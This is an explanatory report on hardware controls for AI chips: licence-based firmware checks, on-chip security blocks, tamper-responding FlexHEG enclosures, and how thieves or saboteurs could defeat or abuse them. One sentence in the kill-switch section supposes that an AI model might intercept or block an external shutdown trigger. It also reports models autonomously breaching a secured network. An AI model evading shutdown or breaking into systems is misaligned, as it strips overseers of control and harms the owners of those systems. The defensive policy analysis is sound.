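In exchange for speed, the design relies on one piece of firmware to make the whole decision. An attacker can try voltage glitching, which briefly disturbs the chip's power supply during a security check so that the processor might skip the check. Petrie wrote in 2025 that glitches against a single mechanism are usually unreliable. But a thief with only one check to beat can keep trying, and Petrie acknowledged that sophisticated physical attacks on single points of failure could defeat firmware-based designs like his earlier one.

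Physical attacks take work on every chip. In 2024 Petrie was more concerned about attacks that could spread to thousands of chips with little extra work. Exploiting a software flaw is the obvious example, because once one person finds the flaw and publishes the method, every owner with the same firmware can use it.

A stolen firmware-signing key would be just as bad. Petrie's design puts the authoriser's public key inside the firmware, where the manufacturer's signature protects it. Anyone who can sign firmware can replace that public key with their own, and then issue unlimited licences or none. Requiring several regulators to sign each licence, as Petrie suggests, would not help, because the new firmware could ignore their signatures.

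This makes the manufacturer's key more powerful than the authoriser's, but it is easier to misuse to escape the control than to shut down other people's chips. A smuggler would willingly install firmware with a forged licence key, while an attacker who wanted to stop the Malaysian server would have to trick or break into the company that runs it.

### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

A blog post by struct (2024) likens the RAND and CNAS proposals to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts how people use films or software they have paid for. Nvidia has already tried to restrict what buyers could do with its chips. In February 2021, it introduced a limiter on cryptocurrency mining with the GeForce RTX 3060. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* also compared that limiter to DRM.

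Nvidia made its new $329 RTX 3060 mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum at about half speed, because miners were buying up gaming GPUs and Nvidia wanted to leave some for gamers. Notebookcheck gives the limited rate as 25 million hashes (the guesses that miners compute) a second, compared with 45 to 50 million without the limit. According to Legit Reviews' *Mistake Enables Full GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining*, the limiter required a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's start-up firmware, and Nvidia had told the technology press that it was "not just a driver thing".

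About a month later, Nvidia's driver version 470.05 restored full mining speed on some set-ups, without anyone having to attack the limiter. It was a test release that Microsoft distributed to members of its Windows Insider programme. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it, but HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* reported that numerous other sites already had copies. This is a real example of the version 10 problem, because the faulty release came from Nvidia itself and the people who most wanted the fault had a strong reason to keep it.

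Nvidia extended the limiter to other cards under the name Lite Hash Rate. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into the company and claimed to have taken a terabyte of data. Nvidia confirmed the loss of employee passwords and some proprietary information, but not the amount, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse* (2022). Venafi quotes the group's threat to leak a large folder of hardware files unless Nvidia removed the limiter from all its 30-series cards through a firmware update. Vumetric's *Nvidia's Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022) says the material the group released included source code and documents on the limiter and on Falcon, a controller used in Nvidia's GPUs.

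The leak also contained two certificates. TechRadar's *Stolen Nvidia code signing certificates used to sign off malware* explains that Nvidia's developers used them to sign drivers and other programs. Criminals signed malware with them so that it appeared to come from Nvidia. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them.

These certificates identified software to Windows. A GPU checks its own firmware with different keys, so the theft does not show that anyone could have forged a licence check. It does show that a leading chipmaker can lose signing credentials, and that an expiry date achieves nothing if the computer checking the certificate ignores the date. Similarly, a disconnected AI chip could not look up whether Nvidia had revoked a stolen key. The revocation would reach the chip only through an update, which a smuggler would never install.

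Miners also used software to get around the limiter. TechPowerUp mentions a card running at 112 million hashes a second, which was possible only with programs such as NiceHash or NBMiner. It says Lite Hash Rate failed to relieve the shortage of gaming cards. Demand from miners collapsed only when cryptocurrency prices crashed and Ethereum switched, in September 2022, to a system that needs no mining.

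### How far the precedent applies

The limiter had no expiring licences and no authoriser. A card ran at full speed unless the limiter detected Ethereum mining, which presumably gave miners a reason to disguise their programs. Disguising a program would not defeat Petrie's meter, which counts clock cycles regardless of what the program is doing. Petrie also expected his scheme to be simpler to build than the limiter, because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. The workarounds in NiceHash and NBMiner are therefore fairly weak evidence against usage licences.

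The accidental driver is much stronger evidence. Any licence check in firmware depends on the manufacturer never signing a release that omits the check or lets owners bypass it, for as long as the chips are worth using. Nvidia signed such a release within weeks, for a product it had just publicised. It would surely take more care with a control that a government required, but the people trying to defeat it would also be better funded than gamers and miners. The limiter's history supports Petrie's recommendation of outside auditors and rewards for people who report flaws, which he makes partly because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and customers undisturbed than about security.

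Mistakes would also affect lawful owners differently. When the RTX 3060's limiter failed, its owners got a faster card. A licensed chip, however, is off by default, so a faulty update that rejected valid licences would stop every chip that installed it. Administrators usually fix a bad update by reinstalling the previous version, but if the update had already advanced the ratchet, rollback protection would prevent this, and the chips would stay off until the manufacturer released a repair.

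## Off-switches built throughout a chip

A licence check in firmware gives an attacker a single target. Petrie's 2025 design instead builds thousands of copies of the check into the chip's circuits. These copies, called security blocks, are spread across the chip, and each is a separate deadman's switch for the circuits around it. They can't be added to a finished chip, so the design loses the firmware version's main advantage, which is fast deployment. In return, Petrie hopes it can withstand a secret project with a billion dollars and real hardware expertise, and ideally also a government that has the chips and is willing to use them openly. The goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design can still succeed if a thief unlocks a handful in a laboratory.

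### Thousands of small locks

Each block combines security logic with essential logic. The security logic generates nonces, checks signatures and reduces the block's usage allowance by one with every operation. The essential logic does a simple job that the chip needs, which could be addition. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that sends data left if the first bit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its job.

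The licence exchange works as it does in the firmware design, except that each block generates its own nonce and needs its own licence. If the eight chips in the Malaysian server had 10,000 blocks each, the cloud company would send the authoriser 80,000 nonces at every renewal and get 80,000 licences back. A small controller on each chip could collect the nonces and hand out the licences. The controller needs much less protection than the blocks, because each block checks the signature on its own licence, so a thief who took over the controller still could not forge one.

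If thieves disable the check in one block, the other 9,999 blocks stay locked, whereas disabling the check in the firmware design would unlock the whole chip. A chip with disabled switches and adders in almost every part produces wrong answers or none. To use the chip, the thieves would have to unlock most of the blocks without disrupting their ordinary work. They might not need every block, because they could rewrite a program to use only the parts of the chip that no locked block controls. To prevent this, Petrie proposes auditing the chip's layout to make sure that every path passes through several blocks.

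Petrie argues that his design reverses the usual imbalance in computer security, where the defender has to stop every attack and the attacker needs only one success. As an illustration, suppose a thief has to defeat all 10,000 blocks on a chip, and an attack works on any given block 99% of the time. The chance of unlocking the chip is 0.99<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>-44</sup>. Even an attack that works on each block 99.99% of the time would unlock only 37% of chips.

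This assumes that the attack succeeds or fails separately on each block. If all the blocks are copies of one flawed design, an attack that works on one will probably work on all of them. Petrie therefore wants several different designs in every chip. He would also randomise the timing of the checks, so that a voltage glitch can't hit every block at the right moment, and add detectors that reset a block's allowance when they sense a glitch.

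Editing the circuits by hand looks hopeless on a large scale. The most common focused ion beams are too coarse for the features of the latest chips, and a thief would need thousands of precise edits per chip. Petrie proposes putting the security transistors right next to the essential ones, so that a slightly misplaced cut would destroy something the thief needs. In 2024, struct argued that the cost of defeating a chip control must grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. Physical edits easily meet that test, but exploiting a flaw common to all the blocks does not.

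### How much of the chip the blocks use

Most of a block is the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie uses the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA), a common and well-tested method, and cites a compact circuit for it with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 per block. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the estimate for the whole chip is:

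- 40,000 transistors × 10,000 blocks = 400 million transistors
- 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5% of the chip

The calculation treats a share of the chip's transistors as a share of its area. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but it leaves out the wiring. Petrie concedes that thousands of extra blocks, though small, could complicate the physical layout. He suggests placing them where a small signal delay wouldn't slow the chip down.

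Ansari thinks the budget of 40,000 transistors "appears tight" and expects the blocks to need extra circuits against physical attack, as payment cards and terminals do. These defences include glitch detectors, circuits that take the same time whatever data they handle, and masking, which mixes secret values with random numbers so that the chip's power use reveals less. The signature circuit alone takes about 36,000 transistors, which supports the objection because it leaves only about 4,000 for the random number generator, the allowance counter, the essential logic and all the defences.

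A larger block would not ruin the design, though. If the defences tripled its size, 10,000 blocks would still take only 1.5% of the transistors. At ten times the size they would take 5%, which a chipmaker would certainly notice, but the designer could then use 1,000 blocks and return to 0.5%. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the exact figure than on whether the blocks would fit.

The time needed to develop and deploy these mechanisms is a more serious obstacle. Ansari notes that no working prototypes of such on-chip mechanisms exist, and cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop them. Wide deployment would take another four years. Until then, most of the world's AI chips would have no blocks, and as struct points out, an adversary will look for chips without the control.

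### Nothing secret on the chip

Part of Ansari's objection is that well-funded criminals could use commercial equipment to carry out side-channel attacks on very small security circuits. In such an attack, the attacker measures something like a chip's power use or radio emissions while it handles a secret, and works out the secret from the measurements.

Petrie's main design stores no secrets in the chip. Each block contains only the authoriser's public key, and the private key never leaves the authoriser. An attacker who photographed every circuit and extracted the public key would be no closer to forging a licence. Masking and constant-time circuits mainly hide secrets, so these blocks need them less than a payment card does. The blocks still need glitch detectors, because a glitch can make a block accept an invalid signature without revealing any secret.

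The public key is part of the circuit's physical pattern, so nobody can change it after manufacture. This removes a weakness of the firmware version, in which anyone who could sign firmware could swap in their own licence key. It also means the authoriser cannot replace a stolen key.

Another drawback of having no secret is that a block cannot prove which chip it is in. A random nonce from a smuggled chip looks like one from a lawful chip, so a dishonest cloud company could mix nonces from smuggled chips with its own and pass the licences on to the smuggler. The authoriser might notice if a company with 1,000 chips requested enough licences for 1,200, but not if 200 of the company's own chips were switched off. The authoriser could also ask for attestation with the GPU's permanent key, but then the scheme would depend on a secret again.

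One of Petrie's alternative blocks would help here. Its nonce combines a fixed ID with a counter, so the authoriser could refuse any ID that belongs to a missing chip. Petrie proposed it for a different reason, that random number generators are hard to verify. The block records each licence in an antifuse, which changes permanently, like the fuses in Nvidia's GPUs. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses.

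He sketches two more alternatives in case someone breaks public-key signatures, perhaps with a quantum computer. In one, the block and the authoriser share a secret 256-bit key. Ansari's side-channel objection then applies in full again, although giving each block a different key would limit what a thief gains by extracting one.

The other alternative uses no cryptography. The factory stores 10,000 random bits in the block, and the authoriser keeps a copy. A nonce picks 50 positions, and the licence consists of the bits at those positions. With monthly renewals and a few restarts, a block would need about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 of its bits. Someone who had recorded all of those licences would know about half the bits of any new one and have to guess the other 25, which takes roughly 2<sup>25</sup>, or 34 million, guesses. If the block accepts one guess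 a second, it would take about a year to unlock a month of use.

### Stopping chips that have done nothing wrong

A thief wants to run chips without permission. A saboteur wants the reverse, to stop the Malaysian server or every licensed chip in a country. Petrie treats this as a threat too, and requires that nobody be able to use the blocks to prevent legitimate work. The same attack can have opposite effects depending on whether a chip needs licences or waits for a stop command:

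| What the attacker does | Chips that need licences | Chips with a stop command |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the signing key | The attacker can run any chip, and lawful chips keep working | The attacker can stop any chip within reach |
| Destroys every copy of the key | All chips stop as their licences run out | Nobody can stop a chip by command |
| Cuts the communication channel | Chips stop as their licences run out | Chips keep running |
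| Coerces the key's holder | Chosen chips stop as their licences run out | Chosen chips stop at once |
| Corrupts the control circuits | Chips may stop at any time | Chips may stop at any time |

The best argument for licences is that someone who stole the key could use forged licences only to add to a chip's allowance, provided the circuit rejects negative amounts. Petrie's 2024 firmware design includes this check. The blocks would need a similar one, or a forged licence could empty a lawful chip's allowance.

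*Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton thesis, presents an off-switch for two GPU designs. A trusted monitor outside the chip sends a 64-byte message, which the switch checks with a secret key stored on the chip before disabling or slowing the GPU. Anyone who extracted that key could forge the message. The check takes about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at the H100's speed. That speed would help in stopping a dangerous AI model, but it would also help a saboteur who had the key. The message must also reach the chip, and Ma and Forzani warn that an AI model or a human attacker may try to intercept or block an outside trigger.

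### Stolen keys and destroyed keys

To prevent theft, Petrie would keep the authoriser's private key in hardware security modules, which are protected devices that sign messages without releasing the key. He would also require several independent parties to cooperate in using it, and give different batches of chips different keys. Nobody can change the public key in a finished chip, so a thief with one batch's private key could license that batch for as long as the chips last, but the other batches would remain protected.

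Destroying every copy of the key is worse for lawful owners, because it would permanently disable their chips. Petrie proposes keeping several encrypted backups in different places, each under strict physical security. This should protect against a fire or a single burglary, but it seems less likely to protect against an insider who knows where all the backups are, or against the loss of the key that decrypts them.

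Backups also make theft easier, because every extra copy is another one to steal. Owners would probably still want many backups, since deletion, unlike theft, would make their chips unusable. A government that worries mainly about smuggling would want few.

An attacker could also copy the key and then destroy every other copy. As the only one able to issue licences, the attacker could then sell them to the chips' lawful owners or refuse them to a rival. Petrie lists theft and deletion as separate attacks, each with its own remedies, but an attacker who combines them can stop chips from working, which theft alone does not allow.

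Mixing several kinds of block makes a chip harder to unlock but also easier to disable, because the authoriser has more to protect. If some blocks check public-key signatures and others share a secret with the authoriser, the chip needs both kinds of licence to run properly. The authoriser then has to keep a private key and a database of every block's secrets, and losing either one would stop the chip.

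### A three-day outage

Cutting the channel is a simpler attack, and the channel can also fail by accident. Besides licences that last for days, Petrie would prepare satellite links and hand-carried storage devices. Carrying the data by hand is practical because a nonce takes up only 16 bytes. A chip with 10,000 blocks produces 160 kilobytes, so the nonces from 100,000 chips would fit on a memory stick. But each delivery is a round trip, because the nonces have to reach the authoriser before it can sign anything. In a national emergency, thousands of couriers might arrive at once, and somebody would have to check who sent them.

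The number of chips that stop in an outage depends on when they renew their licences. Suppose every licence lasts seven days, the chips run constantly, and their expiry dates are spread evenly over the week. If each chip renews only when its licence expires, about a seventh of them need a new licence each day. A three-day outage would then stop three sevenths of the chips, or about 43%.

Now suppose each chip tops up its allowance to seven days once a day. When the outage begins, every chip has between six and seven days left, so almost none stop before day six. They all stop within the following day.

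| Length of outage | Stopped, if chips renew at expiry | Stopped, if chips renew daily |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 14% | 0% |
| 3 days | 43% | 0% |
| 5 days | 71% | 0% |
| 6.5 days | 93% | 50% |
| 7 days | 100% | 100% |

If a full allowance lasts *L* days and chips top it up every *r* days, no chip stops during the first *L* − *r* days of an outage. A stolen chip that stays switched on can run for up to *L* days, and runs for *L* − *r*/2 days on average. With a seven-day allowance, that average is six and a half days if chips renew daily and three and a half if they renew at expiry. An authoriser that wants lawful chips to survive a six-day outage has to let stolen ones run for at least six days too.

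Daily renewal still looks like the better choice. Three extra days of computing are worth little to most thieves, while a cloud company that lost 43% of its chips would probably have to stop serving some customers. But the authoriser would need to limit each top-up, because Petrie's blocks count operations, not days. A chip that sat idle while receiving a full day's allowance every day could build up a reserve of weeks.

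The example also assumes that the chips stay powered. As in the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance. This protects well against theft, because a thief has to unplug a server to take it, but it also lets a saboteur get around the six days of grace. Cutting the network and briefly interrupting the power would stop every chip in the building, and none could restart until the authoriser's licences got through. Long licences don't prevent this, so the data centre would need reliable backup power, and preferably a second route to the authoriser that doesn't share cables with the first.

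### AI attacks on licence servers

A saboteur can also attack the authoriser's own computers instead of the network. Results published on 1 December 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, make this a more pressing concern. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

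*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the network, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

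AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. A configuration mistake also affected the test, which was on a company network, not a licence service. Other tests show that the models have limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in a test on real software and hardware, the model solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the most difficult group.

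*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has also seen more real AI-assisted attacks since September, although they exploit familiar weaknesses. A well-run authoriser would presumably have fixed these. AISI's result is more worrying for such an authoriser, because the models found their own way into a carefully secured network.

A hardware security module would keep an intruder from copying the private key, but the intruder could still stop all licence renewals by wiping the servers that receive and approve requests. With daily renewal of seven-day allowances, the authoriser would then have only six days to rebuild those servers and make sure that the intruder had gone. The intruder could attack again as soon as the servers came back online.

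The safest arrangement would be to sign licences on machines with no network connection and have staff carry requests in and signed licences out. Licences that last for days leave time for this, but a million chips with 10,000 blocks each would need ten billion signatures per renewal, or about 116,000 per second if licences were renewed daily. Unless a later design lets one signature cover many blocks, the authoriser would need a large automated system and would be tempted to keep it online.

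### Pressure on the authoriser

None of these defences helps if the authoriser decides, or is forced, to stop a lawful chip. Petrie does not cover who should get licences, though he mentions national regulators and groups of countries as possible authorisers. Shared control of the keys would make it harder for one corrupt official to issue licences in secret, but refusing a licence is much easier because it only takes inaction. The authoriser could keep asking the Malaysian company for more paperwork until its chips stopped, without anyone breaching their security.

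*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns a related kind of chip control, acknowledges that an authority could use such a mechanism to "arbitrarily restrict particular users' chips". It also describes a good use of this power. If a country that has signed an AI agreement reports some of its chips missing, the other members may suspect that it has hidden them. Refusing licences to the missing chips would reassure the other members without anyone having to find the chips, though an abusive refusal would be technically indistinguishable from this one.

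The power could also become more precise. Petrie suggests that future blocks might accept licences for particular model weights or approved workloads. A regulator could then stop one dangerous model without interrupting lawful work in the rest of the data centre. A government could also stop one company's model because it disliked what the model wrote. Long licences give the owner a few days to object, but a court would have to act very fast to help before the licences ran out.

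### Sabotage inside the blocks

The blocks themselves remain a target. A saboteur may need to break only one, because the chip depends on each of them, whereas a thief has to defeat most of them to use the chip. Petrie's own argument for the design is that a fault in any part of the chip makes the whole computation faulty.

The same is true of accidental faults. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have a failure each year. Petrie accepts that flaws in the blocks could prevent legitimate use, and expects chipmakers to control them with the methods they already use for other circuits. Those methods work well, but chipmakers often turn off a faulty section and route work around it, and a thief could look for a similar route around blocks that the off-switch has disabled.

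Ansari considers sabotage during design or manufacture the most serious threat from governments, because a back door added then can spread to an entire production run. Petrie would audit the final design, then take apart a random sample of finished chips and compare their circuits with it. This should catch a change present in every chip, but it is much less likely to catch a rare one. If a saboteur altered one chip in 1,000, inspectors who took apart 100 chips would miss it about 90% of the time. Altered chips this rare would be of little use to a smuggler, but a training run on 100,000 chips would contain about 100 of them, and they could all fail on the same day.

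Defences against thieves can also help a saboteur. Petrie's glitch detectors reset a block's allowance when they sense interference with the power supply, so someone who could disturb the supply to a data centre might trigger them deliberately and stop the chips. Less sensitive detectors would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real attacks. Malicious software could also stop the chips by taking over the controller that passes licences to the blocks, which has little protection because it cannot forge them. If the software discarded the licences, the owner would see valid ones arrive from the authoriser, but the chips would still stop.

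## Sealed enclosures that disable a chip when opened

Petrie's security blocks depend on there being many of them, because nothing shields them from a thief with the right tools. Another approach seals the whole chip in a box with sensors that disable the chip before an intruder can reach anything important. If this worked, a chip in hostile hands would be much harder to misuse. But anyone who set off the sensors, deliberately or by accident, could destroy a chip whose owner had done nothing wrong.

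The most developed proposal of this kind is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG). The researcher David "davidad" Dalrymple came up with the original idea. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) set the goal of resisting tampering "even from state-level adversaries". ARIA, a British government research funder, then commissioned a three-part report, published in April 2025.

### A second processor inside the box

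The first part of *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in an enclosure with its memory and a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All instructions and data going to or from the chip pass through this processor, so it can check what the chip is doing, encrypt what leaves the enclosure, and block work that breaks a rule.

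The main purpose is to let countries that distrust each other make promises about AI that others can check. A guarantee processor could sign a statement that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the exact amount or anything else about the model. Owners might use the processor just to make such statements, or its firmware could enforce rules set by anyone from the owner to a group of governments.

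Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, work through one such rule, a limit on the arithmetic operations that go into a model. Each guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, but because chips exchange results during training, a simple running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. If B reports only the total of 3,000, A adds this to its 2,000 and gets 5,000, although the two chips have done only 3,000 operations.

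The processors therefore keep a separate count for each chip and attach the whole list to any data they send. The receiver keeps the highest count it has seen for each chip. A's list now shows 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with what the chips already send each other.

A developer could still cheat by stopping just below the limit and loading the partly trained model into a new run as if it were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the system delay it. With a limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a three-month delay, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10<sup>27</sup> this way.

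FlexHEG can also include a deadman's switch that uses firmware updates as licences. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor might have to install an update about every three months. If it missed one, it would block the chip, without damaging it, until it installed the update.

### What the sensors do

The guarantee processor is useless if an intruder can connect wires directly to the AI chip, so the enclosure has to detect anyone who tries. Petrie and Aarne describe walls with a fine conductor running back and forth through them. A drill that cuts or disturbs the conductor changes its electrical properties, which a circuit inside the box measures continuously. Another method detects changes in how radio waves travel inside the box, although researchers had tested a prototype only with metal probes. Other sensors could detect lasers, radiation, voltage glitches and sudden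 changes in temperature. A battery keeps everything running if thieves unplug the server.

The enclosure's walls could also be used to generate a secret key, instead of storing one. Small manufacturing differences give each enclosure different electrical properties, which the chip can measure to produce the key. This is called a physically unclonable function, or PUF. Damage to a wall changes the measurements, which destroys the key without needing a battery. But generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

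A PUF also does not necessarily stop the chip from computing. Encrypting the firmware with the PUF key could prevent the chip from starting without that key, but Petrie and Aarne point out that one rogue employee could leak the unencrypted firmware, and thieves could then use that copy on every chip they had.

One proposal for permanently disabling a chip is to charge capacitors during normal operation and discharge them into the chip when tamper sensors detect an intruder. Engineers could add this to existing designs. Another option is to build thousands or millions of antifuses into the chip and trigger them all at once, but these must be designed in from the start. The crudest method is physical destruction. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reports mixed results from trying it on older Nvidia GPUs and leaves connecting it to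 tamper sensors for future work.

Petrie and colleagues want the tamper response to be completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely. This separation is a major strength of the design, because a hacker who took over the guarantee processor could stop the chip but could not make it blow its fuses.

The separation may be weaker in early versions. Petrie and colleagues expect these to rely on locks, seals, cameras and simple sensors, with a makeshift response that wipes the server's memory and perhaps the code it needs to start. If ordinary server software controlled the wipe, a hacker in another country might be able to trigger it.

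### Enclosures for 20 watts and for 1,200

Manufacturers have sold tamper-responding enclosures for decades, mostly to protect the keys that banks and other organisations use for payments and encryption. NIST's *Certificate #4079* rates IBM's 4769 coprocessor, a card that plugs into a server, at Level 4 overall, the highest level in the US government's FIPS 140-2 standard for cryptographic devices. The certificate now has "historical" status, but only because the standard has expired.

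Petrie and Aarne counted four devices with the top rating in 2025, from IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, although researchers had broken an older IBM coprocessor. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think that governments can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, and say the cost per device is hard to estimate. The cost matters because an enclosure that takes $1 million to defeat would protect secrets badly but would still prevent the large-scale use of stolen chips.

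A small security card is also much easier to seal than an AI chip, because far less heat has to escape through the enclosure. IBM lists a maximum power draw of about 23 watts for the 4769, while Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts of heat, roughly 50 times as much.

An enclosure wall between the chip and its cooler has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If the cooler is inside the enclosure instead, air or liquid has to pass through the wall, and an attacker might be able to insert a probe through the same opening. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid, they suggest a closed loop inside the enclosure that passes its heat to a second loop outside. These ideas are reasonable, but nobody seems to have shown that they work with the heat an AI chip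 produces.

Repairs are another problem, because a technician who opens the enclosure can trigger the same response as an intruder. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, or more than eight times a day. Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. Many of these presumably did not require opening the hardware, but some parts do need replacing.

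Larger boxes are quicker to design and can fit a standard server or rack, but they are more likely to contain a broken part. Suppose each chip has a 2% chance per year of a fault that needs repair. A box of eight chips then has a 15% chance of needing a repair within a year (1 − 0.98<sup>8</sup>), and a rack of 72 has a 77% chance. The manufacturer could include spare chips, which Petrie and Aarne think would be simpler in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks than in Google's grids of chips, where one failure disrupts the routes between the others. A larger enclosure also gives a thief who defeats it access to more chips.

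### How far the design has got

Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated FlexHEG hardware or tested it against physical attack. Some parts do exist. A prototype monitors a chip's power use, and Nvidia's confidential computing already provides some of the encryption. Open-source security processors such as OpenTitan and Caliptra could be a starting point for the guarantee processor. But passing everything through that processor could slow the chip, and Ansari found no published estimate of how much.

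Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they warn that early versions may have to settle for weaker security and simpler rules. They also expect that very good physical security could take several years.

Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027. They estimated that a version engineers could add to existing chips would take two to four years, if it proved easy to integrate. A version built into new chips would need one to four years of design, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for them to displace older ones in advanced AI development. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a chipmaker starts work. Even if Nvidia had started in April 2025, the process would finish between about the end of 2028 and early 2033.

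The 2027 goal therefore looks unrealistic. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly funded research programme to develop this technology, which also suggests that much work remains. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* may create some commercial demand, because it calls for AI chips that can protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware.

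Petrie and Aarne's research plan, which they estimate would cost $10 million to $100 million, starts with an enclosure that only reveals tampering. They suggest a separate project to develop an enclosure that could resist tampering by a government. The first FlexHEG chips would therefore probably not destroy themselves when opened.

### Setting off the alarm on purpose

A false alarm can permanently disable IBM's 4769 card. If a sensor reacts to "tampering or accident", the card erases its protected memory, including a key that it needs to operate, and IBM says there is no way to recover the card. Owners have to keep it within set temperature limits, even in storage, and look after its batteries. The risk of permanent failure is acceptable for a card whose keys have a backup elsewhere, but it would be much harder to accept for a rack of AI chips worth millions of dollars.

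The rate of false alarms depends partly on how many sensors have to agree. Petrie and Aarne suggest using many sensors, each able to trigger the response alone, so that an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one of them. Suppose a chip has ten sensors, and each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a false alarm per year. About one chip in 1,000 would then destroy itself each year, or 100 chips in a data centre with 100,000. If two sensors had to agree, and their errors were independent, the data centre would lose about one chip every 22 years, but a thief who set off only one sensor could open the enclosure without disabling the chip.

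Petrie and Aarne say that false alarms should be rare, but give no figure. An operator with 100,000 chips could probably tolerate losing 100 a year, since it would lose more than that to ordinary faults. Events that affect many sensors at once are a greater danger, because requiring two or even five sensors to agree would not prevent a false alarm. For example, if the cooling fails, every chip in the room heats up quickly. An ordinary chip slows down or switches off and works again once it has cooled, but a chip with a sensitive temperature sensor and a permanent tamper response might never work again.

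This is also how a remote attacker might get around the separation that Petrie and colleagues propose. The attacker cannot send the tamper circuit a command, but may be able to break into the computers that control the building's cooling. Designers could set the temperature limit well above anything a cooling failure would cause, but this would reduce protection against thieves who use heat to interfere with the sensors.

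An intruder in the building has an even easier job, because destroying the chips in the Malaysian server only requires setting off the sensors, not defeating them as a thief would have to do to steal the model. A saboteur could destroy a server without sensors using a hammer, so tamper response adds to the risk mainly when a small disturbance can trigger it. A technician could then ruin dozens of chips in a few minutes, and the damage would look like a series of false alarms.

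A faulty batch of batteries could do more damage than any intruder. If 20,000 enclosures contained batteries from the same batch, they might all fail within a few months of each other. A hostile government could create such a fault deliberately. Petrie and Aarne warn that states might hide back doors in FlexHEG hardware to stop chips at a set time or on a signal. A back door could also introduce small errors that slow a rival's research, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

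How bad all this would be depends on whether the owner can undo the response:

| Response to tampering | Effect on the chip | How a lawful owner recovers |
|---|---|---|
| A record only | Keeps working | Explains the record to an inspector |
| A lock | Stops | An authorised person checks the chip and unlocks it |
| Erased keys | Cannot prove its identity or read protected data, and may not start | The manufacturer installs new keys, if the design allows it |
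| Blown fuses | Stops permanently | Buys another chip |

Thales' *Tamper Events* explains that the company's security modules lock when they overheat, a card is removed or the case is opened. By default, a security officer can clear the alarm and return the module to normal operation. On the 4769, by contrast, erasing a key can be as permanent as blowing a fuse. An AI chip that erased its keys could be recoverable if the manufacturer had a secure way to inspect it and install new ones, but a thief who could trick or bribe the people doing this could also get a stolen chip restored.

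For chips in a data centre that inspectors can visit, a lock or a record combined with key erasure seems enough. This keeps the model secret, and a false alarm puts the chip out of use for days instead of destroying it. Blowing the chip's fuses makes more sense where a hostile army might seize the building.

### Three classes of attacker

Whether a record of tampering is enough depends on who the attacker is. Ansari divides attackers into three classes:

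- **Companies** that want to avoid licence fees or reporting rules. They would mostly look for flaws in firmware or disguise their work. Secure boot and signed firmware can stop much of this.
- **Well-funded groups outside government**, working in countries that tolerate them. They can buy equipment to glitch a chip's voltage or extract secrets from its power use, but would probably attack selected chips, not thousands.
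- **Governments** with specialised laboratories. They can open chips, probe them and edit their circuits, or insert a back door before the chips leave the factory.

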